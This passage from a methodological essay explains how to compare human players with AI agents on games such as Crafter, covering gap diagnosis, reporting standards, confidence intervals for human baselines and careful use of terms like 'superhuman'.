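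An agent with such a head start can still learn slowly. In July 2026, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported little evidence that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved when they played the same complicated board game repeatedly. But when GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 in September, according to ARC Prize, it wrote down each game's objects and rules in a compact shorthand of its own and planned its moves from these notes, so it was learning about the games as it played. Epoch AI's result therefore doesn't describe the newest models, but repeating the same game is a good way to separate learning from knowledge.

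### Finding out what a gap is made of

A researcher who finds a gap between people and an agent can narrow down its causes in five steps, roughly in order of cost.

| Step | Outcome | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the agent's budget | It reaches the human score | It can learn the game but needs more experience |
| | It levels off below | The method lacks an ability, or the reward favours a different way of playing |
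| Inspect individual achievements | A few hard ones account for the gap | The cause is something those achievements have in common |
| | People are behind on easy ones | People were pursuing a different goal |
| Equalise instructions | People without instructions fall to the agent's level | The instructions accounted for most of the gap |
| | People stay well ahead | They know more than the instructions contain, or learn faster |
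| Remove prior knowledge | People slow down and the agent doesn't | The hidden knowledge was part of the human advantage |
| | Both slow down | The new version may simply be harder to see or play |
| Add prior knowledge | The agent then learns as fast as people | Missing knowledge explains the gap |
| | It starts well but doesn't improve | It has the knowledge but learns slowly |
| | It stays behind from the start | Something else is missing, such as memory or control |

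The first test is to give the agent more training steps, because this requires no new human players. Ten times the original budget and then a hundred times is a sensible range. Agents have already learned Crafter with larger budgets, so an inability to learn the game does not explain the gap. But a larger budget alone can't separate slow learning from a lack of prior knowledge, because both make an agent need more steps.

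The achievements where the agent still trails can suggest whether it lacks prior knowledge. On Crafter, these are mainly collecting diamonds and eating ripe plants. A person who has read that saplings ripen has a reason to wait and guard the plant, while an agent that starts from nothing first has to come across a ripe plant by chance. A manual would be less likely to help if the agent trailed on achievements that demand fast reactions.

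An agent such as ITC can't read, so the researcher has to equalise instructions by withholding them from people and letting them discover the rules from the reward. If the agent is a language model, it and the people should get the same instruction sheet, including the quantities that Hafner's paper leaves out. If the model also gets a running list of unfinished achievements, people need one too. Hafner's experts all had instructions, so we can't work out from their results how much the instructions helped.

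Crafter is unusually convenient for the fourth step because it draws its world from a small set of square images, which a researcher could replace with meaningless patterns without changing the rules. New players would see one version or the other, and the agent would train on both as a control. M5 and ITC store squares by their appearance, so the change should hardly affect them, as long as the new patterns are as easy to tell apart as the old ones. Changing the recipes as well would remove the advantage of knowing Minecraft, but it would create a different game that the agent would also have to learn from the beginning.

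The effects of separate masks can't be added up to give the percentage of a gap that comes from prior knowledge. In Dubey and colleagues' game, hiding the objects among decoys added 5.9 minutes to players' completion time, and removing the similarity between platforms added 5.8. All the masks together added 18.2. People seem to use one kind of knowledge to make up for the loss of another, so any such percentage depends on what the researcher hid first.

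It helps to add one kind of knowledge at a time. Giving the agent a manual tests whether it lacked facts, recorded play tests whether it lacked skill, and a text description of the screen tests whether it had trouble seeing. The researcher should then let the agent practise and compare its learning curve with that of new human players from the same starting score. If the agent remains behind even with the manual and a good view of the game, the researcher should next check how it keeps track of what has happened, since better notes alone nearly doubled the model's achievements in *AutoMem*.

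## Writing up a human comparison

A reader can judge a human comparison only if the paper describes how the people played as carefully as it describes how the agent trained, and most papers don't. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduce tests in which an AI model answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 had no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. Only one paper gave a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

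Kang and colleagues also measured how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten of these tests. People got 66.9% right when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse, but six beat people who could take their time. Whether most of the models outperform people therefore depends on a detail that almost none of the 101 papers reported.

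### What to report

Existing conference checklists cover little of this. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compared the checklists of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and the language-processing association ACL with a list of 22 known evaluation problems. Fourteen of the problems had no matching question in either checklist. The questions about human participants ask for the instructions and pay, so an author could answer them fully without reporting how much the players had practised.

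*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a better model. It is a standard for reports on whether an AI system could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. If a report includes a human baseline, it should describe who the people were, how the researchers recruited them and got them to perform, and how their test differed from the AI's, and it should give statistics for their results. If there is no baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison.

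All of this applies to games. A paper on ITC, for example, would have to explain why it takes its human score from Crafter when ITC played Craftax-Classic. The standard's questions about grading matter less, because the game calculates the score. But reports on games also need some items that the standard lacks, such as the number of practice steps, the speed of the game, the time limit and the part of training that the score covers. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that their standard is for judging the reporting, not the test itself. A fully reported comparison can still be unfair, but full reporting lets readers see that it is.

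The description of the players should match the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the AI with the same instructions and tools. That sample would suit a claim about people in general. Many of those adults rarely play video games, so they would probably score well below Crafter's experts, and an agent could beat them much sooner. Cowley and colleagues advise against using players who worked on the project, but Hafner's paper doesn't say whether any of the five experts did, or how he recruited them.

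Authors should also publish the random seeds of the worlds that people played. Crafter generates each world from a seed and the episode number, so an agent could then start in the same worlds as the human players, and neither side would benefit from an easier map.

Readers need to know the agent's step budget, the number of training runs, the form of its input and anything it learned or received before its first step. The budget can change what a result means. The agent that Naderi and colleagues trained for 10 billion steps collects diamonds almost three times as often as the experts, but it used 10,000 times Crafter's standard budget.

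*Optimistic Policy Regularization* shows how to report an agent's result on Crafter. It gives the game's version number and describes a rerun of PPO, one of the agents that Hafner tested. The rerun scored 4.8% and Hafner's scored 4.6%, which shows that the two set-ups are comparable. The paper also says that its results do not establish a "statistically resolved" improvement from its own method. Researchers could run a similar check on people by recording a few new players under the published conditions and seeing whether they score about 50.5%.

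### How certain is the human score?

A human score is an estimate from a limited number of games, but papers often print it as if it were exact. Crafter's experts collected a diamond in 12 of their 100 episodes. To find out which true success rates are compatible with that result, a researcher can calculate a Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of episodes and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.12 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 7% to 20%. The experts ate a plant in 8 episodes, which gives about 4% to 15%. (These intervals, and the other calculations in this section, are not in the papers.)

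The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails for rare achievements. In one of Hafner's groups of 20 episodes, nobody ate a plant. The familiar formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which would mean that experts never eat plants. The Wilson interval is 0% to 16%.

The diamond interval is narrow enough to support some conclusions. For example, EMERALD's rate of 0.5% is far below the interval's lower end of 7%. The uncertainty also has little effect on the experts' Crafter score, which would be 51% with a diamond rate of 7% and 53% with a rate of 20%.

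#### Why five players make the interval too narrow

The Wilson interval treats the 100 episodes as independent, but five people played them, and one person's games tend to resemble each other. Suppose each expert played 20 episodes, and the five found diamonds in 6, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of theirs. The total is still 12, but the individual success rates range from 0% to 30%.

To estimate how well experts in general would do, the researcher should treat each person as one data point. The five rates average 12% with a standard deviation of 11.5 points, so the standard error is 11.5/√5 = 5.1 points. With only five data points, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives 14 points on either side. The interval now runs from zero to 26%. As with the single Atari tester, more games from the same five people would hardly narrow it.

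If each of the five experts had found two or three diamonds, there would be no sign of differences between them, and the Wilson interval would be about right. Nobody can check this, because the published results don't identify the players. One expert may have found all 12 diamonds, in which case the human lead over EMERALD would depend on one person.

An interval of this kind doesn't cover the effect of the playing conditions, which can be larger. On one of the picture tests, the published human accuracy was 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6% in their best condition. These participants answered a sample of the questions with fewer answer options, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens.

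#### Standard deviations and standard errors

Dedieu and colleagues list the human experts' score, 50.5 ± 6.8, in the same column as M5's, 27.9 ± 0.6. The ± 0.6 is a standard error over ten training runs, while the ± 6.8 is a standard deviation over Hafner's five random groups.

Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of groups would give a standard error, but the bigger problem is that the standard deviation depends on the size of the groups, which Hafner chose. Ten groups of ten episodes would probably have given a larger standard deviation, and two groups of 50 a smaller one, from exactly the same play by the experts.

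Each training run starts a new learner, so its human counterpart is one person, not a batch of games. A fair table would give the number of people and the average and standard error across them. If the researchers didn't record who played which game, the table should label the human ± separately from the agents'.

Even a rough standard error for the experts helps to separate strong claims from weak ones. The standard error of their score, calculated from the five groups, is about 3.4 points, though this ignores differences between players.

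| Comparison | Agent | Experts | Difference | Experts' standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5's return against the published human return | 67.4% | 65.0% | 2.4 | About 5 |
| M5's return against the average of all 100 episodes | 67.4% | 59% | 8 | About 1.5 |
| ITC's score | 35.6% | 50.5% | −14.9 | About 3.4 |
| EMERALD's score, after ten million steps | 58.1% | 52% | 6 | About 3.4 |

M5's lead over the published return could easily be due to chance. Its lead over the average of all 100 episodes is much clearer, so M5 earns more reward than the experts did. ITC's shortfall is too large to be due to chance. EMERALD's lead over the experts' score is less than two standard errors, so the claim that it beat them is less certain than it looks.

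### "Human-level", "superhuman" and "human-level efficiency"

Authors often use these words for results that a plainer sentence would describe better. The table gives one published use of each.

| Published words | What the researchers measured | Fairer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Human-level control", in the title of Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* | DQN's score in 49 Atari games, relative to one professional tester | DQN reached at least 75% of one tester's level in 29 of 49 games, after about 38 days of play on each |
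| "Superhuman reward", in Dedieu and colleagues | M5's return after one million steps, and five experts' return on Crafter | M5 had a higher average return than five practised players, but a lower Crafter score |
| "Human-level efficiency", in the title of *Bigger, Better, Faster* | BBF's score in 26 Atari games after 100,000 steps each, relative to the tester | With about as much playing time as one tester had for practice, BBF had a higher interquartile mean, and it beat the tester in 12 of 26 games |

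The phrase "human-level control" obscures the 20 games in which DQN fell short and the fact that "human" refers to one person. Google Research's chart has a similar problem. It sets the tester's score at 100% with no uncertainty, and its error bars for DQN show the standard deviation over 30 evaluation episodes. Those bars show how much the agent's score varied between episodes, but not how much the result would change with another training run or another tester.

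"Superhuman" suggests performance beyond what people can achieve. M5's average return was about 14.8 points, but experts unlocked all 22 achievements in five of their 100 episodes. Dedieu and colleagues say in their abstract that M5 exceeds human performance, but mention only in the body of the paper that its score was lower than the experts'. Many people read only the abstract, so the qualification belongs there too.

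"Human-level efficiency" is the hardest of the three to defend, because efficiency is about how fast a player learns and nobody published the tester's learning curve. The abstract of *Bigger, Better, Faster* also calls the same result "super-human", a term the paper defines as an interquartile mean above 1.0. The paper is more careful elsewhere, and reports that BBF does worse on the full set of 55 games because the other 29 are much harder.

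An author can avoid most of these problems by replacing "human-level" with a description of who played and what was measured, though the sentence will be longer and usually less exciting.

### One sentence with several meanings

Suppose that a paper says ITC "exceeds human performance on Crafter after one million steps". Readers could take this in at least four ways.

| Meaning | ITC | Human players | Is it true? |
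|---|---|---|---|
| It earns more reward per game by the end of training | 72.5% of the maximum | 59% | Yes |
| It has a higher Crafter score | 35.6% | 50.5% | No |
| It needed less experience to play as well | It passed a return of 59% at some point in its first 500,000 steps | Probably 54,000 to 90,000 steps of practice each | Probably not |
| It plays better than people in general | 72.5% of the maximum | Only five experts played | Unknown |

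The sentence also omits that ITC played Craftax-Classic while the experts played Crafter. "After one million steps" describes only the agent, but a reader could easily assume it applies to the people too.

The "no" in the second row might change if ITC's score left out its learning period, as the experts' score does.

A better version for an abstract would be: "After one million steps on Craftax-Classic, ITC had a higher average return (72.5% of the maximum) than five practised players had on Crafter (59%), but a lower Crafter score (35.6% against 50.5%). ITC's score includes all its training episodes, while the players' score excludes their practice." If space is short, "earns more reward per game than five practised players" is accurate.

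### A table to fill in

Authors can put the remaining details in a table like the one below, which uses the ITC result from Kim and colleagues as an example. Entering "Not reported" for missing details helps readers see which explanations for a gap nobody can rule out.

| Item | Human players | Agent (ITC) |
|---|---|---|
| Game and date of publication | Crafter, 2021 | Craftax-Classic, May 2026 |
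| Number of players or training runs | Five experts, recruitment not reported | Ten runs |
| Knowledge before the first step | The game's instructions and general knowledge | No pretraining, but the designers matched its image squares to the game's grid |
| Practice | Several hours, steps not reported | One million steps, plus imagined games |
| Computation | Not applicable | 48.2 hours per run on one graphics card |
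| Goal | Not reported | +1 for each achievement, 0.1 for each health point gained or lost |
| Input | Picture, 600 by 600 pixels by default | Picture, 63 by 63 pixels |
| Speed | Five steps a second by default, actual speed not reported | The game waits for each action |
| Episodes that count | 100, all after practice | Score: all training episodes. Return: the last 50,000 steps |
| Choice of settings | Not applicable | Best of five combinations for the copying step |
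| Average return, % of maximum | 59% (published as 65.0%, from five episodes) | 72.5% |
| Crafter score | 50.5% | 35.6% |
| Spread of the score | Standard deviation of 6.8 over five random groups of episodes, differences between players unknown | Standard error of 0.9 over ten runs |
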